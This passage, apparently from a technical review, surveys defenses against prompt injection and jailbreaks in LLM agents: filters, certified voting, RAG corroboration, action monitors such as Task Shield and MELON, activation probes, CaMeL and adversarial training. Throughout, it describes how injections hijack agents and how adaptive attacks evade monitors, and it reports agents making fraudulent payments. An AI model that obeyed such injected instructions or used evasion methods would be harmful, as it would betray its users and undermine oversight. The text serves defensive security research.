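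The optimized injections from Hofer and colleagues form two blocks of 15 tokens. Checking a 2,000-token web page for them would take roughly (2,000 × 15)<sup>2</sup>, or 900 million, checks. Each check can also raise a false alarm, and the filter based on Llama 2 became less accurate on safe prompts when it had more versions to examine.

Even unlimited computing power would not solve an agent's harder problem, which is recognizing a readable request as an attack. After Erase-and-Check strips the wrapper from a hybrid attack, a document with such a request remains, such as a calendar entry that asks for a friendly email. The theorem's guarantee is only as good as the filter's ability to recognize that document as an attack. The filters in *The Attacker Moves Second* failed to recognize attacks that were adaptively reworded, and Erase-and-Check does not count rewording as an edit.

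Kumar and colleagues also leave out attacks that make a safe prompt look harmful, reasoning that no user would want a legitimate request refused. But an attacker who can write to an agent's calendar might want a refusal, because a planted string that triggers the filter would keep the agent from reading the entry.

### Six defenses against readable jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues tested how defenses perform when an attack violates their assumptions. They ran six defenses on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, producing 13,800 records. For the five defenses that work on single prompts, they used 100 readable jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources. Before looking at the results, they wrote down how each defense should fail if its assumption didn't hold.

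The single-prompt defenses included SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check and a perplexity filter. They also included two other voting methods, semantic smoothing and self-denoised smoothing. Semantic smoothing votes over paraphrases, while self-denoised smoothing hides random words and has the model fill them in before the vote. Four of the six models refused every jailbreak without a defense, so the averages depend mainly on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

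| Defense | Average success of the jailbreaks | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.66% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% |

No defense helped consistently. Under Erase-and-Check, the attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defense erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues had predicted that the rate would not change, because a role-play has no harmful suffix to remove and whatever is left after erasing is still a role-play. Rates identical to two decimal places could also mean that the erasing step did not affect how their software scored the outcome.

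The perplexity filter flagged none of these jailbreaks, so they should have succeeded as often as with no defense. Yet the success rate was 1.8 points lower on average and 13 points lower on Phi-4. A token-ratio rule that ran alongside the filter may explain some of the drop, but the paper doesn't separate its effect. Otherwise the difference is probably noise, in which case SmoothLLM's 1.84-point increase isn't meaningful either.

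The 14-point rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, which Pratap and colleagues emphasize, could be due to chance. It is hardly larger than the drop under a filter that detected nothing, and a p-value of about 0.03 is weak evidence among 30 comparisons with no correction for their number. Pratap and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that scrambled characters weaken a borderline model's refusals. The fall from 56% to 28% on Granite under self-denoised smoothing is harder to attribute to chance.

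The sixth defense monitors whole conversations for signs that a user is splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. In 6,000 such conversations, it flagged only 12% of the successful jailbreaks and 15% of the failed ones.

These results don't refute any theorem, because the attacks fell outside the stated conditions. The prompts were also fixed texts written without knowledge of the defenses, so an adaptive attacker should do at least as well. They were jailbreaks, not injections into an agent. Erasing the right passage would remove an injection, so the flat line for Erase-and-Check may not carry over to agents, but the defense would still have to identify which passage is the attack.

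### Why a readable instruction doesn't fit an edit budget

A newer certificate for text makes the limits of counting edits easy to calculate. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, divide the input into a fixed part, such as the system message, and a payload that the attacker may edit. Each copy in the vote shows the model only k of the payload's N tokens, chosen at random. If the attacker changes R tokens, the probability that a copy contains none of them is

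P(Z = 0) = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k).

Those copies are identical to what they would have been without the attack, so their votes can't change. The overall decision is safe if more than half of all copies are unaffected and vote correctly.

Suppose the model votes correctly on 99% of the copies of a 100-token payload. If each copy shows ten tokens, the vote can withstand six changed tokens, because about 52% of the copies contain none of them. If each copy shows 50 tokens, changing one token can flip the vote, because that token appears in half of the copies.

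Cheng and colleagues print a looser condition, which certifies a radius of R if the winning share of the vote exceeds the other share by more than 1 − 2P(Z = 0). For copies of 50 tokens, this would certify a radius of six changed tokens, even though about 99% of the copies would contain at least one of them and the attacker could control those copies' votes. The printed formula must therefore contain an error, and any radius calculated from it is too large. The error doesn't affect their experimental result, in which the method reduced the success rate of gradient-based jailbreaks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2% after they had trained the model to recognize harmful requests from fragments.

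A bare request to email a greeting to a given address takes perhaps 20 tokens, and the fake administrator's order was a whole paragraph. Certifying an agent against 20 changed tokens in a 100-token text would require each copy to show at most about three tokens, which is too little of a calendar entry for any agent to do its job.

Larger models and better training would not remove the conflict, because legitimate information is as short as malicious information. The guest list the user asked about may be only a few names long. If no change of 20 tokens could affect the agent's answer, replacing all the guests couldn't affect it either, and the answer would be useless. In the workshop example, the attacker only had to change 10 a.m. to 11 a.m., which may be a single token. An agent that reports the time correctly has to change its answer when that token changes.

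An edit certificate could still protect a coarser decision, such as the agent's choice of tool. Whether the agent answers or sends an email shouldn't depend on the names in a guest list, so one could try to certify that choice and leave the answer uncertified. But the attacker's 20-token request would still exceed any edit budget small enough for the agent to read the page.

### Counting corrupted sources

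The conflict disappears if the budget limits how many documents the attacker controls but not what they contain. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with PatchCleanser, takes this approach for systems that retrieve passages from the web and answer questions from them. It assumes an attacker who knows the whole system and can insert a fixed number of malicious passages, with any text, in any position.

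The RobustRAG defense has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. A malicious passage can control the answer based on it, but it can't affect the answers based on other passages. For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote. If it retrieves ten passages, one of them malicious, and the nine benign passages split seven to two between two answers, the malicious passage's single vote can't change the winner. In general, an attack can't change the winner if its lead among the benign passages is greater than the number of malicious passages.

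Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and gives the model only those with counts above a threshold to write a final response. One malicious passage can raise any keyword's count by one, so an attacker can add keywords that were just below the threshold but can't remove any. To certify an answer, the procedure tries every combination of the keywords the attacker could add and records the worst result.

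On questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack and could certify 38%, while ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly and could certify none. In tests with actual attacks, including prompt injections, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%. The evaluation focused on cases with one malicious passage in ten, and the method can't work unless useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones.

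A system could use search rankings to decide which passages to trust more. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples passages according to their rank or another measure of reliability, and its guarantee holds with high probability. Xiang and colleagues ignore rankings because attackers can manipulate them. The better choice depends on whether attackers find it harder to raise a page's rank or to publish a second page. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also proposes a provably robust way to combine retrieved passages.

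Counting passages is a problem for agents because one attacker can publish many pages. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, count control domains instead. A control domain is an organization or account that an attacker could take over, along with everything it issues. If a national sanctions list copies a United Nations list, an attacker who corrupts the UN list corrupts both, so the two count as one. The count for a fact is the smallest number of domains whose corruption would affect every piece of evidence for it.

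Their system certifies actions such as paying an invoice. Before the agent reads any untrusted document, the system fixes from the user's request what kind of action to take, which transaction it concerns and which sources may contribute. The model then reads each source separately and extracts the payee, account and amount. If N independent sources report a value and at most k are corrupt, the system accepts a value that at least N − k of them support, provided no other value could reach that number. The true value always reaches it. A false one can't when

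N > 2k.

If two of five sources are corrupt, the three honest ones outvote them. If two of four are corrupt, the vote can tie, and no rule could tell the honest pair from the corrupt pair, so the system has to abstain and consult a person. A stricter rule that requires all sources to agree prevents wrong payments as long as one source is honest, but it lets a single corrupt source block the payment.

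Pandey and colleagues tested five models on 80 payment tasks each. In 54 of these tasks, one of five sources contained an injection meant to redirect or change the payment.

| Model | Fraudulent payments by an undefended agent | Unsafe payments the system accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% |

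The system seldom abstained, and it recovered the right payment even when the model had accepted the corrupt source as true. It had no failures in 54 attacks per model, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. The theorem guarantees zero failures if its assumptions hold, so the experiment mainly tests whether a real model extracts values from honest documents reliably enough.

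The proof applies to both readable and meaningless attacks. A fake invoice, a forged approval or an optimized string can each corrupt only one source's vote. The same should apply to an optimized picture if the model reads each image in a separate call. However, these experiments used only readable injections, and Pandey and colleagues did not run a fully adaptive attack on live models. The guarantee would not cover an agent that works from screenshots containing several sources. A screenshot of a shopping page, for example, puts the attacker's photo and competing photos in one image, so the model can't read them separately.

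All the sources also pass through the same model. An attacker who compromised the model or its provider could corrupt every vote at once.

Independent sources are scarce in practice. Among 70,966 people and organizations under sanctions, about three quarters had only one issuer, and about 15% had three or more separate issuers. Three is the minimum for tolerating one corrupt source without abstaining. Pandey and colleagues also looked for evidence of where 450 JavaScript packages came from. For 16% of the packages, three sources appeared to be independent, but two of them depended on GitHub, so no package had three independent sources. These figures are upper limits, because the issuers may share information in ways that the data doesn't show.

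Pandey and colleagues prove that when only one source reports a fact, no system can safely act on it without something the attacker can't tamper with, such as a list of approved bank accounts. AgentDojo has one source per fact, so a system that relied on corroboration would abstain throughout the benchmark. The calendar agent has the same problem with its guest list, but a system that fixes the permitted action from the user's question would still have blocked the email to a stranger.

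## Do checks on the agent's actions work against both?

The calendar agent did no harm by reading the attacker's text. The harm came when its software sent an email. A defender could therefore leave the input alone and control what the agent does, and the case for this rests on two premises:

1. A hijacking does harm only through an action, whether the attacker used a readable order or an optimized patch.
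2. Software can enforce a rule about actions without examining the input that led to them.

If both are true, a good rule about actions should stop both kinds of attack.

The first premise holds only if "action" includes everything the agent sends out, replies as well as tool calls. *Imprompter* stole personal data through an image link in a reply. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 66 attacks that their tool-call monitor had missed. In 48 of them, the attacker could succeed with text alone, such as a reply urging the user to buy something expensive.

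The second premise is true of a blunt rule, such as a ban on sending email. But an agent should send email when the user asks for it, so most useful rules compare the action with the user's request. Many monitors make this comparison using a language model that also reads the outside content, and any monitor that reads untrusted content can itself be attacked.

The argument also needs a third, usually unstated, premise that the harmful action differs from the actions the user's task requires. Most of the problems come from this premise.

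### Comparing each action with the user's task

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, check whether an instruction serves the user's goals, whether or not it looks harmful. A language model extracts the instructions from every message. Those from the user become the goals. Those in tool results, and in the agent's own plans and tool calls, need to contribute to at least one goal. For each instruction e and goal t, the model assigns a score c(e, t) between 0 and 1, and the system adds them up:

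C(e) = Σ<sub>t</sub> c(e, t).

An instruction with a total of 0 counts as misaligned. Task Shield blocks a misaligned tool call and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's goals, so that it can try again.

In the calendar case, the user's only goal is to find out who else is invited. Reading the event contributes to that goal, but emailing a stranger does not. Task Shield could detect the mismatch at two points, first when the calendar record arrives and again if the agent tries to send the email.

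On GPT-4o, Task Shield lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest fixed attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. It also raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. The attack still succeeded most often in Banking (6.25%), perhaps because both the user's tasks and the attacker's tend to be payments there.

Task Shield's scores are lenient on purpose because agents have to explore. For example, searching recent files is a reasonable way to look for a budget the user wants to share, even though the search may not find it. But this also lets an injected step pass if it seems to help the user even slightly. Task Shield can catch an email to Bob when the user named Alice, but if the right account number appears only in a bill, the user's request contains no number to check the agent's against.

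Jia and colleagues tested only readable injections. An optimized patch would contain no instruction for the extraction step to find, but the resulting tool call would still be ordinary text, so the second check could compare it with the user's goals. That should work if the checking model receives the tool call and the user's request but not the image.

### Running the agent again without the user's request

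MELON relies on a different sign of hijacking. If an injection has taken over, the agent's next action A should depend on the tool results O′ and hardly at all on the user's task T or the agent's earlier actions H:

P(A | T, H, O′) ≈ P(A | O′).

MELON tests this by running the model a second time. In this masked run, the model receives all the tool results so far, gathered into one document, with a neutral request to summarize them and follow any instructions they contain. MELON stores every tool call from the masked run and compares each call from the real run with the stored ones. If a similarity score exceeds 0.8, it stops the agent before the call takes effect. For an email it compares only the recipients, and for a payment only the recipient and the amount.

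In the calendar case, the masked run would read the fake order and call the email tool with the stranger's address. If the real run made the same call, MELON would stop it. If the real run ignored the order and answered the question, MELON would find no match and the user would get the answer. An input filter that recognized the order would have blocked the calendar record in both cases.

MELON reduced the average success rate of four fixed attacks on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. Without an attack, the agent completed 68.04% of user tasks, down from 80.41%, and the second run roughly doubled the number of model calls. MELON also raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks. In all of these tasks, the user had told the agent to act on outside text, for example by paying a bill. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, because the agent was about to obey unverified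 instructions. That is fair, but the alarms also keep the agent from finishing what the user asked it to do.

The paper also offers a guarantee for a version that takes an average over n masked runs with different neutral requests. If the average similarity for attacked runs is μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of missing an attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With n = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03% (the paper prints a slightly lower figure). But it assumes that μ is above θ, meaning that the masked runs usually reproduce the attack. If they don't for a given injection, more runs won't help. The adaptive search in *The Attacker Moves Second* beat the single-run version in 76% of cases.

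Nobody seems to have tested MELON on optimized images. Zhu and colleagues left out image attacks because the ones available to them succeeded only 1% of the time on GPT-4o. We can therefore only infer from MELON's design how it would handle an optimized patch.

Suppose a patch in the desktop wallpaper makes an agent write a command that copies a private key. The masked run would receive the same screenshot, but its neutral request to follow any instructions would not help trigger the command, because the patch contains none. However, Aichberger and colleagues optimized their patches over many tasks, and the patches also worked on tasks left out of the optimization. Such a patch could well produce the same command in the masked run, and MELON would then catch it without anyone having to interpret the pixels. A patch tied to one request or one screen layout might do nothing in the masked run,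 so MELON would miss it. MELON would probably also miss Seip and Hein's altered product photos, since an agent that only has to summarize a shop's page has no reason to buy anything.

So MELON's best chance is against general-purpose patches, which are also the most useful to an attacker who can't predict the user's request.

### Reading the model's internal state

Some monitors check a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the input and choosing an action. An attack of either kind has to change these numbers to change the action. An early monitor of this type, from *Get my drift?* (2024), compared a model's activations before and after it read outside text.

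Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Just before the model responds, the probes predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On attacks, applications and system prompts that were all absent from training, the best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979, where guessing would score 0.5. On two models, the probes also scored above 0.99 on injections that a search had rewritten until they hijacked the agent.

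The models followed these injections despite the internal sign, so when the probe's score is high, Dong and colleagues start the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections. In difficult AgentDojo settings, attacks on Qwen3-8B had succeeded 47.2% of the time, and the warning cut this to 2.9%. On Qwen3.5-27B, where the rate had been 34.6%, no attack succeeded any longer.

However, high probe scores can be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, built a simple classifier from seven numbers, such as the position in the conversation and the length of the tool output. The classifier used nothing from inside the model and still scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the usual kind of test. AgentDojo's injections appear at predictable points and make the text longer, so a probe can score well by detecting timing and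 length.

They then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. Probes trained by Dong and colleagues' method flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments in familiar applications. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the attack's format. Adding such cases to the training data and using a different classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11%. At a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications and 82% in new ones. False alarms matter in practice because each one triggers a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

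All of this evidence concerns readable injections. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) probes an agent that works from screenshots, but its attacks are a visible banner, a planted page element and a poisoned tool result. The closest evidence on optimized pixels comes from studies that don't involve agents. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) detects altered images from the way CLIP-style models match them against a set of general prompts. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes gradient-optimized images among its test attacks, but these are jailbreaks. The standard probes reacted strongly to text that merely looked like an instruction, so a probe trained on sentences might not recognize a patch at all.

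Probes also need access to the model's internals. *DriftNet* (2026) reads only the log of the agent's steps, so a company can use it with a closed model.

### Deciding what to do before reading anything

A monitor lets the agent attempt anything and tries to catch the bad attempts. Developers can instead build the agent so that outside content can't make it attempt additional actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs that do this, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

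In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls from the user's request before reading any outside content. For the question about the networking event, the list would contain one calendar search. Software would refuse a call to the email tool because it isn't on the list. It would do so whether the attack used readable instructions or a meaningless perturbation, since the list was complete before the calendar record arrived.

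The protection is weaker when the task needs a powerful tool. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the plan contains a calendar search and an email to John's address. An injection in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

CaMeL takes the separation further. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program. A second, quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the program can pass around without the privileged model seeing their contents. For the email to John, the program would be roughly:

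```
x = calendar.read(today)
x = quarantined_model("format this data", x)
email.write(x, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The program fixes the control flow (which calls happen and in what order), so outside content can only change the data in x. If the quarantined model read an image, an optimized patch could corrupt its answer, but it would still be only a value in x. This is an inference from the design, because the published comparisons use readable attacks.

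CaMeL also labels its data, a technique called information-flow control, which another system, FIDES, uses as well. Every value carries a label such as "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything computed from it inherits the label. If one input to a calculation is untrusted, so is the result:

label(f(a, b)) = the less trusted of label(a) and label(b).

Before each call, the software checks the labels against a policy. The policy might block any payment whose account number came from an untrusted document, or any email that would send private data to an outsider. The software can apply the policy without examining the document's contents.

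### What the restrictions cost

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Ji and colleagues compared several of these systems, including IsolateGPT, a plan-then-execute system, and Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules about tools and their arguments.

| Defense | Success of the strongest fixed attack | User tasks completed, no attack | Tokens used, compared with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
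| None | 47.7% | 80.4% | 1 |
| Task Shield | 2.1% | 83.5% | 63 times |
| MELON | 1.0% | 72.1% | 6.7 times |
| IsolateGPT | 0.8% | 37.1% | 0.5 times |
| CaMeL, automated parts only | 1.4% | 59.8% | 0.6 times |
| Progent, handwritten rules | 0.0% | 72.2% | 1.0 times |
| Progent, rules written by a model | 5.3% | 77.3% | 1.1 times |

The differences in security are too small to rank these systems, but they differ widely in usefulness and token use. Task Shield kept the agent fully useful, partly because it gives feedback where other monitors stop the run, but it used 63 times as many tokens. CaMeL used fewer tokens than the undefended agent but completed far fewer tasks. Completion fell from 70% to 25% in Travel, from 90% to 57% in Slack, and from 94% to 75% in Banking, but by only 2.5 percentage points in Workspace. CaMeL's fixed program can't adapt when the first results are not what the model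 expected, and travel bookings probably need more adapting.

The second column warrants some caution. The attacks were all fixed, readable templates. The figures for Task Shield and MELON exactly match those in their original papers, so they may not be new measurements. Ji and colleagues switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration, including policies that might have stopped some attacks. Progent's perfect score came from rules written by people who knew the tasks well.

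Some attacks got through systems that were supposed to be secure by design. In one case, CaMeL's program tried to convert a restaurant review into a number. The conversion failed, and the error message, which quoted the review and the injection inside it, went back to the privileged model for debugging. The model then added the attacker's hotel reservation to the program. The attack worked because the software violated CaMeL's otherwise sound principle that the planner never sees outside content.

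CaMeL also did worse on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where attacks succeeded 7.15% of the time. Some of the benchmark's tools belong to the attacker and closely resemble the ones the user needs, so a plan can include a malicious tool before the agent has read anything.

### Proofs about 25 agents

Experiments like these can't show that every attack fails. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) presents a framework that addresses this with proofs. It compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside content. The agent is "relatively secure" if an injection reveals only what the reference agent could also reveal.

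To make this precise, take two runs with the same attacker input and different secrets, σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub>. If the attacker sees something different in the two runs, the agent leaks that pair of secrets. Relative security requires, for every pair,

the agent leaks (σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>) ⟹ the reference agent leaks (σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>).

The attacker may use a different input against the reference agent. Suppose a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar causes no new leak, because an honest request would have revealed the same information. There is a new leak if the injection makes the assistant add a password reset code, which no honest request would reveal.

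The framework doesn't depend on how readable an attack is. The attacker chooses a function that determines which content the model will treat as instructions and which call each instruction triggers. That content could be an English sentence or a string of gibberish. Dongol does not discuss optimized images, but the definition doesn't seem to exclude them.

The main theorem concerns a "fence", a monitor that withdraws tools. If the fence permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, then every plan is relatively secure. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof assistant Isabelle checked this result and the rest of the theory.

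Of the 25 example agents, ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on the assumptions. Several of the "secure" verdicts cover only the one attack in the example. The details of a check can change the verdict. A fence imposed just after the agent reads an email is too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session. Asking the user to approve the email tool is insecure, because an injected email can use up the approval before the real one is sent. Asking the user to approve the exact message is secure unless the attacker can observe when it arrives.

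Two of the examples model CaMeL's labels. In one, the monitor blocks any outgoing message that contains private data. This is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but it also blocks the legitimate reply the user wanted. In the other, the program sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both messages are public constants and pass the label check, yet the choice between them can reveal a private fact. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to close this gap, but Dongol leaves that mode for future work.

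Another example marks untrusted text and relies on the model to respect the marks. It leaks, because the attacker controls what the model obeys. The verdict becomes "secure" only if we assume that the model respects the marks. Instruction-hierarchy training is meant to make that assumption true, but adaptive attacks have repeatedly disproved it.

A monitor that blocks every call satisfies relative security, and so does an agent that can do nothing useful. Relative security also doesn't limit how much an attacker can learn at once. If the reference agent tells a stranger whether one guess at a password is right, then some guess could tell any two passwords apart, so an injection that sends the whole password doesn't count as a new leak.

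The framework also doesn't cover hijackings that reveal no secrets, such as the harmless greeting in the calendar example. Restrictions on the email tool would still have blocked that greeting.

### When the permitted action is the harmful one

Limiting which tools an agent may use doesn't control what it does with them. In one of Ji and colleagues' tests, a user asked IsolateGPT to refund 10.00 to a friend. The plan was to look up recent transactions and then send money. A transaction record contained an injection, and the agent sent 100.00 to the attacker's account. Sending money was in the plan, so the system allowed the transfer.

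A stricter rule could have required a payment of exactly 10.00, since the user had stated the amount. The recipient is harder to check, because the user said only "my friend" and the account number had to come from the records. Labels would mark that number as untrusted, but they wouldn't show whether it is correct. The system then has to refuse the payment, ask the user or check the account against a trusted list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people asked too many such questions get tired and approve unsafe actions.

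False information causes the same difficulty without any injected instruction. Choi and colleagues' forged maintainer comment led coding agents to run the kind of command the user had authorized. Cutting the agent off from outside claims would prevent this, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that it would also block genuine approvals. Altered product photos cause the same difficulty, since a rule can cap the price but can't detect that the photo influenced the choice.

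Agents that work from screenshots are the hardest to restrict and the most exposed to optimized pixels. They usually choose each step from what is on the screen, so there is no complete plan to fix in advance. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call because a reference agent would have no plan to follow.

An agent's clicks are also hard to judge in isolation. A call to send an email includes the recipient, but a click at a given point on the screen could open a review or buy a product. To apply a rule about clicks, software therefore has to identify what is under the pointer, which undermines the second premise of the argument. In a browser, it can often look this up in the page's code. On a desktop, the screenshot may be the only evidence, and the attacker may have altered it.

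Typed commands are easier to check. In *AgentHijack*, the patches made agents type commands into a terminal, and a rule could forbid any command that accesses the folder with the user's private keys. Banning the terminal would have blocked the user's own tasks, which all needed it. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the keys, would prevent their theft whether the attacker used a readable instruction or a patch. If the user's task required the agent to have the course notes that another attack deleted, a sandbox would not protect them.

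## Can one training regime cover both kinds of attack?

Adversarial training means generating attacks against a model and training it to respond correctly to them. Including both readable instructions and optimized patterns in the training data may not protect a model from both. In research on image classifiers, training a classifier to resist one kind of altered image has sometimes made it more vulnerable to another.

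### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the conflict is unavoidable in one simple task. A classifier must guess a label y, either +1 or −1, from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue equals y with high probability. Each weak clue is a random number with mean yη, where η is tiny, so one weak clue is almost worthless but the sum of them all is informative. With 10,000 weak clues and η = 0.02, the sign of the sum gives the right label about 98% of the time.

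A spread-out attack can change every clue by up to 2η. This is enough to turn all the weak clues against the true label, but not to flip the strong one. A concentrated attack can change the clues by a total of 2, which is enough to flip the strong clue but hardly changes the sum.

Suppose the true label is +1 and a spread-out attack flips the weak clues. The classifier then receives a strong clue for +1 and weak clues for −1. If the true label is −1 and a concentrated attack flips the strong clue, the classifier receives the same kind of input. No classifier can tell these cases apart, so every classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

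The conflict was milder on real images. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photos, a network trained on spread-out changes classified 71.0% of photos correctly under spread-out attacks, and a network trained on concentrated changes classified 66.2% correctly under concentrated attacks. A network trained on both scored 61.1% when the attacker could pick the better attack for each photo, compared with the 66.2% it could have reached without any conflict. Joint training was still far better than ignoring one attack, since the network trained only on spread-out changes scored 16.4% in the same test.

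Attackers can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network to recognize handwritten digits despite either faint noise or a small rotation and shift, and it scored 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one. When the attacker could apply weaker versions of both at once, the score fell to 62.6%. A hybrid attack on an agent similarly puts optimized tokens around a readable request.

The proof assumes that no clue survives both attacks, but agents do have such clues. Neither a fake order nor a meaningless string in a calendar entry can alter the user's question or the genuine markers that label the entry as tool output. A model that took its instructions only from the user's part of the input would resist both, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single defense for agents. It is still unknown whether training on one kind of attack teaches a model to rely on those clues in general or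 only to recognize that kind of attack.

### Training on injections that keep improving

SecPO, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, trains only on readable injections. It uses stronger attacks than Meta-SecAlign does and changes what the loss compares the model with.

For each of 19,157 training examples, an attacking model makes 240 attempts to find an injection that works on the current version of the defended model. The searches start from different pretexts, including claims of authority, urgency and role play. A judge model rates each response from 1 to 10 for progress toward the attacker's goal, and the highest-rated injection is used in the training example even if it didn't fully succeed. As the defended model improves, the attacking model has to find better wording. The whole process took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for Llama-3.1-8B. To train the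 larger Qwen3.6-27B, Chen and colleagues reused the injections found against Llama.

The other change concerns the reference model. Meta-SecAlign's loss measures how far the model in training has moved from the undefended model's response to the same injected input. But the undefended model often obeys injections, so this comparison holds the new model close to insecure behavior. Chen and colleagues would prefer to compare it with an ideal model that satisfies two conditions:

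π<sub>ideal</sub>(y | x<sub>inj</sub>) = π<sub>ideal</sub>(y | x<sub>clean</sub>)

π<sub>ideal</sub>(y | x<sub>clean</sub>) = π<sub>0</sub>(y | x<sub>clean</sub>)

An injection makes no difference to the ideal model, and without one it behaves just like the undefended model π<sub>0</sub>. Nobody has such a model, but the two conditions together give

π<sub>ideal</sub>(y | x<sub>inj</sub>) = π<sub>0</sub>(y | x<sub>clean</sub>).

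The right-hand side is easy to compute, because the developers made each injected input from a clean one. The SecPO loss is therefore

L = −log σ( β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x<sub>inj</sub>) / π<sub>0</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x<sub>clean</sub>)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x<sub>inj</sub>) / π<sub>0</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x<sub>clean</sub>)] ),

which is the DPO loss with the clean input in both denominators.

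For any single example, the two losses push the weights in the same direction but with different strength. In the earlier example of the prime numbers and the anagram, suppose the injection originally shifted the undefended model's preference toward the anagram by 40 in log-probability. When the example's effect on the weights under DPO has faded to about a tenth of its initial strength, its effect under SecPO is about 15 times as strong as under DPO, because SecPO counts the original shift as something training still has to undo. An example whose injection never had much influence gets no such boost.

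On AgentDojo, the genetic search with up to 800 attempts hijacked Qwen3.6-27B in 78.8% of cases after Meta-SecAlign training and in 8.8% after SecPO training. The lower figure is 7 cases out of 80, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 17%. The SecPO model completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% for the undefended model. On DTaP-Bench, which has harder prewritten injections, the attack success rate fell from 45.9% to 7.6%. The protection carried over to agents even though the training examples were single questions without tool calls.

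Two features of the AgentDojo test helped the defense. The agent received the user's request again after each tool result, which is itself a mild defense, and the 80 cases included no Banking tasks. Meta-SecAlign had the same advantages, so neither feature explains the improvement over it.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on the stronger attacks with the old loss, to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the new loss. They tested these models on SEP, the benchmark that plants stray instructions in data.

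| Model and test attack | Fixed injections, DPO (Meta-SecAlign) | Optimized injections, DPO | Optimized injections, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained attacker | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
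| Qwen3.6-27B, trained attacker | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Both changes helped. On Llama, the stronger attacks account for most of the improvement. On Qwen, the new loss matters more against the two searches, perhaps because the training injections had been optimized against a different model. The comparison doesn't include a version with fixed injections and the SecPO loss, so it doesn't show how well the loss alone would work against an adaptive attacker. It also covers only SEP, so we don't know how much of the drop from 78.8% to 8.8% on AgentDojo came from each change.

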